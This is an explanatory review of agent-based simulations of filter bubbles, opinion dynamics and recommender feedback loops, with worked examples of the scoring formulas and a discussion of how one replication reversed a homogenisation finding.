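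Gottron and Schwagereit don't explain why contacts shrink so quickly under the author filter. An explanation follows from the scoring formula if we assume that the smoothing constant is 1, inboxes start each round empty, and the program breaks ties at random.

If Ana has seen n messages from a friend and approved a of them, that friend's score is then (a + 1) / (n + 2). A friend whose messages she has not yet seen scores 1/2. One rejected message lowers this to 1/3, and three approvals out of four raise it to 2/3. For any value of the smoothing constant, a score falls below 1/2 only when rejections outnumber approvals.

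Suppose Ana has 58 friends and approves of nothing. A friend she has seen n times scores 1/(n + 2), so each appearance lowers that friend's ranking, and the filter next shows the friends she has seen least. About eight friends fill the 20 places, so all 58 appear within about seven rounds. Her active contacts over ten rounds are close to 100%, because she gives no approvals that would keep some friends at the top of the ranking.

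Suppose Ana approves 90% of messages, whatever they are about. All scores are tied in the first round, so a random choice of 20 messages would include messages from about 17 of her friends. Most of these friends get an approval and move up to 2/3 or higher, while the other 41 stay at 1/2. The 17 send about 40 messages a round, twice as many as the feed can hold, which leaves no room for anyone else. For any one of them, the chance that rejections will ever outnumber approvals is (1 − p)/p, where p is the approval rate, which gives 0.1/0.9, or 11%, at 90% approval. Ana has no preference between her friends, but the random draw in the first round permanently removes most of them from her feed.

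At lower approval rates the same thing happens more slowly. If she approves of 30% of messages, everyone's score eventually drops below 1/2, so every friend gets tried. The scores of friends she keeps seeing settle near 0.3. But she rejects the first three messages from about a third of her friends, which leaves each of them with a score of 1/5. As long as enough others score higher, the filter won't show her the messages that could correct a low score. This fits the finding that the author filter reduces contacts as soon as agents give any positive feedback.

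The content filter's turning point at around 60% also makes sense. The filter favours unfamiliar words only while an agent approves of less than about half of what she sees, and messages with such words often come from friends she hasn't heard from lately.

The well-developed theory of multi-armed bandits addresses this problem. In a multi-armed bandit, someone must choose repeatedly between options of unknown value and learns only about the option chosen. A "greedy" rule always chooses the option with the best estimate so far and never tries another just to learn more. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins, 2026) describes the classic failure, in which a greedy rule tries two options once each, the better one happens to fail and the worse one to succeed, and the rule keeps choosing the worse one from then on. The paper's estimate of an option's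 value has the same form as the author filter's score.

Suppose Ana would approve of 74% of Clara's messages and 44% of Ben's, and her feed has room for only one of them. There is an 11% chance that she disapproves of Clara's first message (26%) and approves of Ben's (44%). Clara then has a score of 1/3 and Ben 2/3. As Ana sees more of Ben's messages, his score falls towards 0.44, but that is still above Clara's 1/3, so the feed may never show Clara again.

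Banihashem and colleagues prove that such failures can still occur in their model when each person makes several choices in a row and has a reason to experiment. They also note that greedy rules can succeed when the options are related in the right way. Friends are related in this way under the content filter, since approving of a football message from Ben raises the score of everyone who writes about football. Under the author filter, feedback on Ben's messages does not affect Clara's score.

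One remedy is to add randomness to the ranking. Thompson sampling, a standard bandit method, can keep the same counts as the author filter but replaces each score with a random draw from the range of plausible values. A third of the time, a friend whose messages Ana has never seen would then outrank one with three approvals out of four. Still, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) found in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* that Thompson sampling didn't prevent narrowing in their simulation. They compared five recommenders that each showed a user five items at a time, and all except random selection quickly narrowed to the five items that clicks reinforced most. Their user's interests shift with every click, however, so the result may not apply to agents like Ana.

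### Whether users can get out

Gottron and Schwagereit think users can escape the bubble, because on average they still receive messages from outside their core interest, which "technically allows them" to retrain the filter if their interests change. With a core share of 73%, about five of 20 messages are peripheral. The best-connected agents see four peripheral messages under the author filter and two or three under the content filter.

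This is a reasonable inference from the feeds, but the simulation doesn't test it, because no agent's interests change. The formulas suggest that leaving a filter bubble could take a long time. Suppose the author filter has shown Ana all of Ben's messages for 100 rounds, 242 in total, and she has approved of 194 (80%) and rejected 48. If she then loses interest in everything he writes, his score drops below that of an unseen friend only after another 147 rejections, or about 61 rounds. The counts never expire, so the longer she has used the filter, the longer it takes to adjust. Seeing a few peripheral messages also helps less under the author filter, because they all come from friends whose scores are already high, and approving of them raises those scores further.

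A simple, direct test would be to give every agent new interests at round 100 and count the rounds until its core share recovers. Core share would probably recover much faster with a filter that gave less weight to old ratings over time.

### Too few messages to filter

The 73% figure is hard to reconcile with the number of messages agents receive. The following check, which isn't in the paper, uses the published average of 2.42 messages per friend and starts by assuming that the program empties every inbox between rounds.

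In an average round, the two-thirds of agents with eight friends or fewer see every message they receive. An agent with five friends, for example, gets about 12 messages for 20 places, so no filter can change its core share, which is the fraction of its friends' messages that are core. Gottron and Schwagereit's preliminary tests suggest that this fraction is 5–20% for most of the community.

Agents with slightly more friends could not reach a much higher core share. Ten friends send about 24 messages. If 5–20% of these are core, there are between one and five core messages, and even a perfect filter could reach a core share of only about 24%. Repeating the calculation for every number of friends, with the most favourable figure of 20%, gives a maximum average core share of about 26% across the network. Random variation in the number of messages could add a few percentage points, far too few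 to reach 73%.

But other reported figures fit the same assumptions well. If 20% of messages are core, a perfect filter could raise the core share for the best-connected group to about 91%, and the content filter reached 87%. When agents prefer peripheral messages, the filter can remove core messages only from the feeds of the better-connected third, so if 18% of incoming messages are core, the average core share can't fall much below the reported 13%.

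If old messages stay available, as in a literal reading of the published pseudo-code, the 73% figure is no longer a problem. After 100 rounds, an agent with five friends has 1,210 messages to choose from, of which between 60 and 240 are core, more than enough to fill 20 places. Keeping only some of the old messages would also work. *Modelling Opinion Dynamics in the Age of Algorithmic Personalisation* (Perra and Rocha, 2018) simulates a fixed friendship network in which users also see at most 20 posts. The posts a user saw last time go back into the pool along with the new ones, and the program deletes the rest. Under that rule, Ana's feed could collect core messages one or two at a time until it contained little else.

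But if inboxes store messages, the average core share of 13% looks too high. Every inbox would hold hundreds of peripheral messages, so a filter that can reduce core share to 4% for the best-connected agents should reduce it to a similar level for everyone. Storing messages would also make the author filter more extreme, since a single favourite friend could fill the whole feed after about nine rounds.

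Neither reading easily accounts for all the figures. The classification of mixed messages could partly explain them, or some detail of the program that the paper doesn't mention. Someone would have to rerun the model under both rules to find out. Until then, the direction of the effect is more trustworthy than the average of 73%.

### What random selection would show

Gottron and Schwagereit compare their filters with each other and across rating habits, but they don't report a baseline in which each agent sees a random selection of incoming messages. Without one, it isn't clear how much of the narrowing comes from personalisation and how much from having only 20 places.

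Under random selection, core share would equal the fraction of incoming messages that are core, which was 5–20% in the paper's preliminary tests. The upper plateau would then be at least 53 percentage points above this baseline, and the lower plateau of 13% might not differ from it.

The limit on places affects active contacts more. A hub with 200 friends can hear from at most 20 of them, or 10%, in a round under any filter. With random selection and an inbox that starts each round empty, this hub would hear from about 9% of its friends in one round and 63% over ten. An agent with 58 friends, the average for the best-connected group, would hear from about 29% in one round and 97% over ten. A ten-round figure of 60% would therefore be a clear sign of narrowing for the agent with 58 friends, but not for the hub. Since Gottron and Schwagereit put both in the same group, the group's average is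 hard to interpret without a run that uses random selection on the same network.

Runs in which agents have no preference between core and peripheral messages can't replace that baseline, because the author filter can still settle on a few friends, as the example with 90% approval shows.

Perra and Rocha included random selection as their reference. In their simulation, 100,000 users each hold one of two opinions, post it to their friends, and adopt opinions in proportion to what they see. When 20% of users started with the minority opinion, random selection kept its share at around 20%. A filter that put posts matching the user's own opinion first reduced it to between 6% and 9%, depending on the network. Because the share stayed level under random selection, the filter accounts for the whole drop.

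Perra and Rocha also found that hubs weakened the filter's effect. The minority opinion kept 8% in a network with hubs, and 6% in a comparable one where nearly everyone had a similar number of friends. Gottron and Schwagereit found that hubs are the most affected, but they measured what the hubs themselves see, while Perra and Rocha measured opinion in the whole population. Perra and Rocha suggest that hubs make it harder for the filter to hide the minority view. Another reason may be that roughly half of the users in their network with hubs have only two friends, and so receive few posts for a filter to hide.

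## Opinions, friends and recommendations: the triple-filter model and a model without any filter

The agents in Gottron and Schwagereit's 2016 simulation keep the same interests and friends throughout, so a filter can narrow what they see but can't change what they think. In the triple-filter model, from Geschke, Lorenz and Holtz's *The triple-filter bubble* (2019), agents change their opinions in response to the information they accept. Information can get lost at three filters. A cognitive filter in the agent's head rejects information too far from its current views. A social filter limits what the agent hears from others to what its friends post. A technological filter, the recommender, picks items to suit each agent.

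### Positions, memory and acceptance

Agents and pieces of information each have a position in a square "attitude space". Each axis represents one attitude and runs from −1 to +1. For example, one axis might run from left to right in politics and the other from opposing vaccination to supporting it. Agents start at random positions. In each time step, one new piece of information appears at a random position and reaches every agent at once, like an item on the national news.

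An agent accepts a piece of information with probability

P(d) = D^δ / (D^δ + d^δ),

where d is the straight-line distance between the agent and the information. D is the latitude of acceptance, the distance at which the agent is equally likely to accept or reject. The sharpness, δ, controls how abruptly acceptance gives way to rejection around that distance. D is normally 0.3, and the example below uses a sharpness of 20.

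Suppose Ana is at (0.10, 0.20). A news item at (0.34, 0.30) is √(0.24² + 0.10²) = 0.26 away from her, so she accepts it with a probability of 0.3²⁰ / (0.3²⁰ + 0.26²⁰), or 0.95. An item at (0.31, 0.48) is 0.35 away, and she accepts it with a probability of only 0.04. With a sharpness of 2 instead of 20, the two probabilities would be 0.57 and 0.42, so her cognitive filter would barely separate the items.

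Ana can remember 20 pieces of information. Once her memory is full, she forgets one at random whenever she accepts another. After each change she moves to the average position of everything she remembers, and this position represents her opinion.

At the start, the program links the agents into a network of two-way friendships, with 20 friends each on average. If the researchers switch on social posting, every agent posts one randomly chosen item from its memory to all its friends in each step. The friends treat a post like news and accept or reject it according to its distance. If there is a recommender, it replaces the common news item with one close to each agent's own position.

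### What each filter adds

Geschke and colleagues compared twelve combinations of these conditions. The cognitive filter alone produced echo chambers, provided that everyone received the same news from a central source. Two agents who start close together accept mostly the same items, so their memories become similar and they move towards each other.

These clusters still have information in common. *Filter bubbles in an agent-based model where agents update their worldviews* (Lorenz and Gunes, 2025), co-written by one of the model's creators, returns to the model and explains how to recognise a bubble. The program measures each agent's average distance to the items in its memory and to other agents who remember the same items. If the other agents are closer than the items, there is probably a filter bubble.

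For example, Ana may remember an item 0.25 to her right. Someone 0.25 to the right of the item may remember it too, and that person is 0.5 away from her. Shared information links people with different views if this happens often, but not if everyone who remembers Ana's items is within 0.05 of her.

With posting switched off, the agents in Lorenz and Gunes's example run formed loose clusters, but shared information still connected everyone indirectly. With posting switched on and all other settings unchanged, the agents formed tight, separate groups. Lorenz and Gunes attribute the separation to reposting. If a few more agents than average happen to be in one part of the space, items from that area appear more often in other agents' feeds and attract more agents to it. Every agent still receives every new item, so friends aren't filtering the news, but new items that could link two emerging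 groups "drown" in the reposts.

By a rough calculation, posting could make Ana's memory turn over about 20 times as fast. The area within 0.3 of her covers about 7% of the attitude space, so she accepts about one news item in 14. Without posting, a full memory would take about 280 steps to turn over. With posting, she also gets about 20 old items from her friends in each step. If these are spread evenly over the space, she will accept one or two of them, and her memory could turn over in about 14 steps. Information then survives only if agents keep reposting it, and more agents are likely to repost an item that is close to a crowded part of the space.

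When Geschke and colleagues added social and technological filters, the echo chambers became more distinct and less connected. The recommender probably contributes to this by removing the common news, the only source that could show the same item to two distant groups.

These results are about changes of opinion more than the narrowing of what each person sees. Ana's cognitive filter limits her to items within about 0.3 of her position before any friend or recommender is involved. The other filters mostly affect whether the people who share her information also share her opinions. The results also depend heavily on the value of 0.3, because an agent that accepted items from anywhere in the space would have no reason to join one group rather than another.

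### A version with a working recommender

A recommender that knows every agent's exact position is unrealistic. In *The Bubble Machine*, Fuckner, Bašić and colleagues (2022) at the Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences rebuilt the triple-filter model as an open-source web tool with a collaborative filter, which doesn't need those positions. They also added a measure of opinion change, the distance between an agent's current opinion and its "innate" opinion. If Ana starts at (0.10, 0.20) and ends up at (0.13, 0.24), her innate distance is 0.05.

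The Amsterdam group's results were broadly similar to those of the original model, but neither its recommender nor a simple social network in which users shared items reduced diversity. With the recommender, agents stayed closer to their innate opinions than when they picked items at random. Pariser had warned that people could get "stuck in a static, ever-narrowing version of yourself", and the results matched the "static" part of that warning but not the "ever-narrowing" part.

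The cognitive filter may explain both findings. Under random selection, Ana rejects most of what she sees because it is too far away, so the variety of what she accepts is already limited and a recommender can reduce it only a little further. If the recommender also favours items near the centre of her memory, accepting them hardly changes her position. Fuckner and colleagues report no figures, so it isn't clear how similar diversity was with and without the recommender.

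They also found that a small change to the recommender could increase diversity. The modified version picks items near the edge of the user's latitude of acceptance instead of items close to the user's opinion. The acceptance formula shows why this might work. When Ana's memory is full, accepting an item at distance d moves her by d/20 on average, so showing her the item moves her by an expected P(d) × d/20. With a sharpness of 20, this is 0.0025 for an item 0.05 away, 0.012 for one 0.26 away and less than 0.001 for one 0.35 away. The expected shift is largest at a distance of about 0.26, just inside the edge, because she usually rejects items much further away and accepting a much closer one barely changes her opinion.

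### Homogeneous groups without a filter

Geschke and colleagues still found clusters when they switched off both the friends and the recommender. Törnberg (2025), in *Online Homogeneity Can Emerge Without Filtering Algorithms or Homophily Preferences*, also removes opinion change. His agents never change their minds and see an unfiltered sample of their group, but they can leave the group.

The model adapts Schelling's work on segregated neighbourhoods to online forums and chat groups. The program randomly assigns 100 agents to 20 communities and gives each agent one of two opinions. In each step, it picks one agent, who meets k = 10 randomly chosen members of its community. If the share who agree with it is at or below a threshold θ, the agent moves to another community at random. The outcome measure is the probability that two agents who meet at random within a community disagree. It is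 0.5 if opinions are fully mixed and 0 if they are completely sorted.

Törnberg ran the model for 100,000 steps, ten times for each threshold. Very low thresholds produced no meaningful segregation. At around θ = 0.1 the outcome changed abruptly, and at 0.12 the communities became almost completely segregated. At 0.2 this often took only a few steps. In Schelling's original model, segregation typically begins at a threshold of about 0.3.

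The title slightly overstates the result, because the agents do prefer people like themselves, though very weakly. At θ = 0.12, an agent is content if two of the ten people it meets agree with it.

The sudden change at 0.1 comes from counting people in whole numbers. Below 0.1, an agent leaves only if nobody in its sample of ten agrees with it. Just above 0.1, it also leaves if one person does. If s is the share of like-minded people in the rest of the community, the probability of leaving rises from

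(1 − s)¹⁰ to (1 − s)¹⁰ + 10s(1 − s)⁹.

Törnberg calculates both for an evenly mixed community, where s = 0.5. The same formulas give the other rows of this table.

| Like-minded share of the community | Chance of leaving per turn, θ just below 0.1 | Chance of leaving per turn, θ = 0.12 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.01% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| 40% | 0.6% | 4.6% |
| 30% | 2.8% | 15% |
| 20% | 11% | 38% |
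| 10% | 35% | 74% |

Each agent gets about 1,000 turns in a run, so in an evenly mixed community it would leave about once at the lower threshold and about 11 times at the higher one.

The cascade of exits at θ = 0.12 works like this:

1. A community is evenly split between supporters and opponents of some policy. By bad luck, one opponent meets nine or ten supporters and leaves.
2. The remaining opponents are now a slight minority. If their share falls to 40%, each has a 4.6% chance of leaving per turn, compared with 0.2% for each supporter.
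3. Every opponent who leaves makes it more likely that the others will follow. At 20%, more than a third leave when their turn comes.
4. Each of them joins another community at random. Where opponents are scarce, the newcomer soon leaves again. Where they are common, the newcomer stays and makes that community less comfortable for its supporters, who begin to leave in turn.
5. Once everyone in a community agrees, nobody has a reason to leave, and any newcomer who disagrees leaves at the first opportunity.

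Mixed communities can therefore turn into uniform ones, but a uniform community almost never becomes mixed again.

The small size of the communities probably speeds this up. With 100 agents in 20 communities, the average community has five members, so an agent with ten encounters must meet some members more than once. Few communities that small start out evenly mixed. If Ana has four companions with random opinions, the chance that at most one agrees with her is 31%. With one like-minded companion out of four, she has a 24% chance of leaving per turn, and with none she is certain to leave. Many communities are therefore close to tipping from the start. All of Törnberg's runs use these sizes, so they don't show whether forums with thousands of members would sort themselves at such a low threshold.

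### How filtering could keep a group mixed

Törnberg argues that a filter could slow or stop this process by making users feel less outnumbered. Suppose 30% of Ana's community agrees with her. At θ = 0.12, she has a 15% chance of leaving on each of her turns. If a recommender makes each like-minded member twice as visible to her, they account for 0.6/(0.6 + 0.7), or 46%, of the people she meets, and her chance of leaving falls to 2%. If she stays, the other members of the minority are less likely to leave too.

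The same filter would narrow Ana's feed and keep her community diverse, so whether a study found a filter bubble would depend on whether it measured what she saw or who belonged to her community. Törnberg makes this argument in his discussion but doesn't simulate it. Testing it would be simple, since changing whom each agent meets takes only one extra line in the program.

Törnberg doesn't expect the same cascade on networks such as X or Bluesky, where people follow individuals instead of joining groups. If Ana unfollows Ben, her own feed changes, but Ben's other followers have no new reason to unfollow him. Törnberg cites studies that find more mixing of opinions on X than on group-based platforms such as Reddit and Telegram.

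### When the platform suggests friends

In a network of individual links, a platform can still influence who meets whom by recommending new friends. *How Recommendation Algorithms Shape Social Networks* (Veider, Jäger and Tang, 2026) compares users who find friends freely with users who choose from "friend of a friend" suggestions.

Veider and colleagues' model has 100 agents, split evenly between two opinions. In each step, a randomly chosen agent either copies a neighbour's opinion or replaces one of its links with a link to an agent who agrees with it. The new friend can be anyone in the network in the free version, but must be a neighbour's neighbour in the recommended version. They ran each combination of settings 500 times on three types of network.

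With frequent relinking, the free version typically splits the network into two large camps, one for each opinion. The recommended version breaks it into many small echo chambers, which Veider and colleagues define as disconnected groups of at least two agents with a single opinion. In networks that start with tightly knit circles of friends, the most common size of an echo chamber is only about 8% of all agents. Many other agents end up with no links.

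The rules suggest that the network breaks apart because agents are recommended only friends of friends, who are always in the same connected part of the network. Once a group has broken away, no recommendation can reconnect it. An agent who has lost every friend has no friends of friends, so it can't receive recommendations or appear in anyone else's. Under free choice, agents can befriend any like-minded agent, which can restore the connection.

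In both versions, agents replace links only with links to people who agree with them. The model therefore assumes a strong preference for similar friends, and the recommender changes only the effects of that preference. When Veider and colleagues weakened the preference so that one new link in ten went to someone with the opposite opinion, the version with recommendations produced mostly isolated agents, but still more echo chambers than the version with free choice.

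### How agents influence one another

In models where opinions change, the effect of a filter depends heavily on the rule for how agents influence one another. In *Opinion dynamics*, Starnini, Baumann and colleagues (2026) review the field and find that models of polarisation lead to different and sometimes conflicting conclusions about its causes because they use different rules. Polarisation here means that most people move to one of two opposite extremes and few remain in between.

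The triple-filter model is a "bounded confidence" model, in which people listen only to views fairly close to their own. A filter that hides very distant opinions therefore has little direct effect, because its users would have ignored them anyway. Its effect comes mainly from the opinions it shows instead.

Mäs and Bischofberger showed in 2015 that two other rules lead to opposite predictions about personalisation. Keijzer and Mäs explain the contrast in *The complex link between filter bubbles and opinion polarization* (2022). In a reinforcement model, like-minded people make each other more extreme, for instance by exchanging arguments for what they already believe. In a rejection model, people shift their opinions towards those they roughly agree with and away from those they strongly disagree with. A filter that shows people mostly similar views increases polarisation in the reinforcement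 model and reduces it in the rejection model.

Suppose that opinions run from 0 (against a policy) to 1 (in favour), and that Ana is at 0.3 and Clara at 0.9. Starnini and colleagues describe a simplified argument-exchange rule for reinforcement, in which Ana's opinion is the share of the arguments she remembers that are in favour. She might remember three in favour and seven against, while Clara remembers nine in favour and one against. When they talk, a random argument of Clara's replaces a random one of Ana's. On average, this raises Ana's opinion by (0.9 − 0.3)/10, from 0.3 to 0.36, so talking to Clara makes her more moderate.

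Now suppose a filter hides Clara, and Ana talks only to people who also have three arguments in favour and seven against. Each conversation is as likely to raise her opinion as to lower it. But one kind of argument will eventually disappear from the group by chance, and nobody inside can bring it back. If everyone is equally likely to talk to everyone else, there is a 70% chance that only arguments against the policy survive and the whole group ends up at 0. If a similar process takes Clara's group to 1, the population is fully polarised.

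For rejection, *Polarization on Social Media* (2024) gives a formula that covers attraction and repulsion together:

new opinion = old opinion + α × w × (other person's opinion − old opinion), with w = 1 − γ × |difference|.

α is the persuasiveness of the message, and γ controls how quickly influence weakens with disagreement. If γ is above 1, influence turns negative when the difference exceeds 1/γ.

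With α = 0.5 and γ = 2.5, users push each other away when their opinions differ by more than 0.4. Ben, at 0.5, differs from Ana by 0.2, so w is 0.5 and she moves from 0.3 to 0.35. Clara differs from Ana by 0.6, so w is −0.5 and Ana moves away from her, to 0.15. If the filter hides Clara, Ana stays near 0.3 and keeps talking to Ben. Someone who shares Ben's views can then talk to someone closer to Clara. Keijzer and Mäs explain that a chain of these moderate contacts can gradually draw even extreme users towards consensus.

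The filter and Ana's and Clara's starting opinions are the same in both cases, but hiding Clara removes a moderating influence under one rule and a provocation under the other.

*Polarization on Social Media* also reports 320 runs of a model with 50 agents that use rules like these. Each agent interacts only with those whose opinions are most similar to its own. The runs vary the size of this bubble and the repulsion threshold, which is the difference in opinion at which agents begin to repel each other. With small bubbles, the threshold made little difference to how far apart opinions ended up, unless even slight disagreement repelled agents. When bubbles covered about 80% of the population, agents who tolerated a lot of disagreement reached consensus, while those who tolerated little split into two camps at opposite ends of the scale. Bursting a filter bubble could therefore lead to consensus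 or to polarization, depending on how much disagreement people tolerate.

To choose between the rules, the researchers ran two experiments, with 199 and 272 Dutch Facebook users. Participants gave their opinions on development aid and on tax deals with multinationals before and after reading an argument written as a Facebook post. On average, they moved towards the argument, but they moved less when it was further from their own view. There was only weak evidence of repulsion, and only when the disagreement was very large. With values estimated from these responses, the simulation suggested that less personalisation would reduce polarisation.

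That supports Pariser's side of the debate, but the evidence is limited. The experiments measured how people responded to a single argument, whereas the simulation applies the estimated response many times. Most participants were highly educated, and the researchers had targeted people interested in politics. The researchers also chose moderate topics, development aid and tax deals, on which people might still change their minds. If more heated subjects provoke stronger repulsion, the same simulation could give the opposite result.

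## Recommenders retrained on their own effects, and a replication that reversed the finding

Most of the recommenders in those opinion models follow a fixed rule, but companies regularly retrain theirs on users' past choices, some of which were responses to earlier recommendations. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2018), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated a community whose recommender is retrained this way. They concluded that repeated retraining makes users' choices more alike than their tastes justify. When researchers rebuilt the simulation in 2021 and changed one line of code, two of the recommenders appeared to make users less alike than ideal recommendations would.

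### Algorithmic confounding

Suppose a music service puts a pop song at the top of Ana's list and she plays it. She may love pop, or she may have played it only because it was at the top. If the next version of the recommender treats her play as a free choice, it will overestimate how much she likes pop and show her more of it. Chaney and colleagues call it algorithmic confounding when a platform models its users' behaviour without accounting for the influence of its own recommendations.

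Confounding can hide differences between users' tastes. Krauth, Wang and Jordan (2022), in *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference*, give the example of one user who likes drama and horror films and another who likes drama and science fiction. If the recommender happens to show both users a drama first, both rate the film highly, and the recommender keeps showing them dramas. It never collects the ratings for horror and science fiction that would tell the two apart. If it showed films at random, the users' ratings would soon show the difference.

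The same problem affects tests of recommenders. Researchers usually hide part of a dataset and check how well a new system predicts the hidden choices. If an older recommender influenced those choices, a new system that resembles the older one has an unfair advantage. Chaney and colleagues point to MovieLens, a film website whose ratings many researchers use as test data. The site recommends films by collaborative filtering, so other collaborative filters will probably do well on its data.

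### Known value, unknown value and rank

In Chaney and colleagues' model, the value V that an agent gets from an item has two parts:

V = P + Q

The agent knows part P in advance, for example from a film's description, but doesn't know part Q. The platform knows neither and tries to estimate their total. If Q were always zero, agents would know exactly what they liked and wouldn't need advice.

Each agent has fixed preferences over 20 attributes, and an item's value depends on how well its attributes match them. In every round, each agent consumes exactly one item that it hasn't consumed before. It picks the item with the highest

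f(n) × P, where f(n) = n^−0.8

and n is the item's position in the recommended list. The function f represents the fact that people mostly click on items near the top. It equals 1 for the first item, 0.57 for the second, 0.16 for the tenth and 0.03 for the hundredth. Chaney and colleagues chose it to approximate observed click rates, and they report that their results held for other choices of f.

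Suppose the tenth item on Ana's list is a jazz album with a known value to her of 0.60, and the first is a pop song with a known value of 0.10. The album scores 0.16 × 0.60 ≈ 0.095 and the song scores 0.10, so she plays the song, although she knows she would like the album six times as much. If the album were ninth, it would score 0.103 and she would choose it.

P makes up 98% of V on average, and with the published settings this share varies by well under a percentage point between items. An agent's own ranking of the items is therefore almost exactly right, and it would choose nearly perfectly from an unordered list. Agents learn almost nothing new from the recommender, which affects them by making good items easier or harder to reach. The model therefore leaves out most of a recommender's role in introducing people to things they would never have considered.

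### Six recommenders, trained once or every round

Chaney and colleagues compared six recommenders:

- Popularity ranks items by how many agents have consumed them, so everyone gets the same list.
- Content filtering learns from an agent's past choices how much it likes each attribute.
- Matrix factorisation uses only the record of who consumed what.
- Social filtering ranks items by what an agent's connections have consumed. The program connects agents who have similar preferences.
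- Random puts the items in random order.
- Ideal ranks items by their true value to each agent, which no real platform knows.

The baselines are random recommendations, which show what happens without any learning, and ideal recommendations, which show how alike agents would become if everyone got the best possible items. Some similarity is expected even in the ideal case, because people with similar tastes should end up with some of the same items.

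A community has 100 agents and gains ten new items per round. Chaney and colleagues repeated each simulation with ten random seeds and averaged the results. They say in one place that a simulation runs for 1,000 rounds, but both of their training schedules add up to 100 rounds.

In the single-training schedule, agents see only new items in random order for 50 rounds. The recommender then trains once on their choices and recommends items for another 50 rounds. In the repeated-training schedule, the random phase lasts ten rounds, and the recommender retrains in each of the remaining 90 rounds on all the data so far. In both schedules, the program keeps mixing new items into everyone's list to represent what people find without the recommender's help.

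To measure homogenisation, the program pairs each agent with the agent most similar to it according to the recommender. It calculates the Jaccard similarity between the sets of items the two have consumed, then subtracts the similarity the same two agents would have under ideal recommendations. A positive result means the recommender has made the pair's consumption more alike than their tastes justify.

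### What Chaney and colleagues found

When the recommenders were trained only once, paired agents soon became slightly more alike than under ideal recommendations, but the difference then disappeared. With retraining every round, every recommender except the random one made paired agents more alike than ideal recommendations did, and the gap kept growing. The results are mainly in graphs, with no figures in the text for the size of the gap.

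Chaney and colleagues also paired agents at random to see whether the whole community was converging. Popularity-based recommendation had the largest effect. Matrix factorisation and social filtering had similar, smaller effects. Content filtering had the smallest effect, though it was still larger than the ideal recommender's.

This convergence didn't bring a matching gain in value. Agents who got less value than ideal recommendations would have given them were generally the most homogenised. Chaney and colleagues suggest that a recommender may serve people with unusual tastes badly because its simplified picture of the community doesn't capture those tastes.

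Retraining also amplified each recommender's effect on which items sold. Matrix factorisation and content filtering homogenised agents about equally, but matrix factorisation concentrated demand on fewer items, giving a higher Gini coefficient. Two platforms with similar levels of homogenisation could therefore affect the people who make the items quite differently.

The contrast between the two schedules is weaker evidence about feedback than it first appears. A recommender trained only once can suggest only items from the first 50 rounds, while agents keep coming across newer ones, so its effect may fade because its catalogue gets old. A recommender that retrains every round has fresh items as well as feedback, and the comparison can't separate their effects.

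### One line of code

In *Simulation as Experiment*, Winecoff, Sun and colleagues (2021) describe their Princeton University group's replication of this simulation. The same four researchers report it in full in the *T-RECS* paper (Lucherini and colleagues). They worked from the published description and ran each recommender 400 times instead of ten. With the original pairing, they got similar results. Retraining every round homogenised agents much more than training once, and the random recommender was close to the ideal one.

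Early in the work, however, the group had misunderstood the pairing and matched each agent with the one whose true preferences were most similar, instead of the one that was most similar according to the recommender. The two versions differ by one line out of hundreds.

When agents were paired by their true preferences, the ideal recommender homogenised them more than matrix factorisation and content filtering did, and far more than the random recommender did. From these results alone, a reader would conclude that two common kinds of recommender keep similar people too far apart.

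For example, suppose Ana and Ben love jazz, and Clara and Dan love rock. Each plays three albums from a set of four jazz albums (J1 to J4) and four rock albums (R1 to R4). Early on, Ana and Clara happened to play the same album, and so did Ben and Dan, so the recommender treats Ana as similar to Clara and Ben as similar to Dan.

| | Ana | Ben | Clara | Dan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With ideal recommendations | J1, J2, J3 | J1, J2, J4 | R1, R2, R3 | R1, R2, R4 |
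| With the actual recommender | J1, J2, R1 | J2, J3, R3 | J1, R1, R2 | J3, R2, R3 |

With the actual recommender, Ana and Ben share one album out of five, for a similarity of 0.20. Ana and Clara share two out of four, for a similarity of 0.50. By symmetry, the figures are the same for the other two users.

| Pairing rule | Actual recommender | Ideal | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| True taste (Ana–Ben, Clara–Dan) | 0.20 | 0.50 | −0.30 |
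| Recommender's estimate (Ana–Clara, Ben–Dan) | 0.50 | 0.00 | +0.50 |
| All six possible pairs | 0.23 | 0.17 | +0.07 |

The rows use the same listening data but pair users differently. Pairing by the recommender's estimate of taste selects people it has been treating alike, so their similarity is high. If the estimate is wrong, it can pair a jazz fan with a rock fan, which also lowers the baseline because they would share nothing under ideal recommendations. Pairing by true taste raises the baseline, because ideal recommendations give two jazz fans mostly the same albums. Any mistake that separates them then counts as a reduction in homogenisation.

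The baseline may also explain why the random recommender's results differ so much between the two versions. Its estimates of the agents contain no information, so pairing agents by those estimates probably matches ones with unrelated tastes, who would have little in common even under ideal recommendations. Pairing by true taste matches agents who would share a lot under ideal recommendations, but random lists prevent that overlap.

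### Which question each pairing answers

Pairing users by the recommender's estimate tests whether people the system treats as similar end up with the same items more often than their tastes would justify. This is a good way to look for the drama-lovers' problem, in which the system treats different people as alike. It is also practical, since a platform has its own estimates but can't observe anyone's true preferences.

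When agents are paired by true taste, the measure tests whether those who really are similar become more alike than they should. Winecoff and colleagues favour this pairing because the pairs stay the same throughout a run, whereas the recommender's estimates change each time it retrains. They add that the pairs are the same for every recommender, so recommenders can be compared directly. With the original measure, a difference between two recommenders could come from what agents consumed or from who was paired with whom.

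Winecoff and colleagues consider both definitions reasonable, but neither supports the simple claim that recommenders "homogenise users". A negative result under true-taste pairing also doesn't necessarily mean that the recommender serves users well. In the example, Ana and Ben are less alike because each is listening to a rock album that an ideal recommender would have replaced with jazz.

Their result doesn't overturn Chaney and colleagues' finding that the whole community converged, because that finding came from random pairs. Random pairing approximates the average over all pairs, and in the example that average increases slightly. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025), in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, calculate that average directly and find that homogenisation depends on the recommender.

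The link between homogenisation and lost value is more open to doubt. When a recommender misjudges an agent, it gives that agent worse recommendations and probably also pairs it with an agent with different tastes. The ideal baseline for that pair is low, so its measured homogenisation is high. Homogenisation and lost value could therefore be correlated partly because of how homogenisation is measured, even if becoming more alike did the agent no harm.

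### Whether feedback is the cause

Krauth and colleagues tested the causal claim more directly. They compared a matrix factorisation recommender that learned from users' responses to its own recommendations with one that learned from responses to randomly chosen items. Both made personalised recommendations, so comparing them isolates the effect of feedback better than comparing training schedules does.

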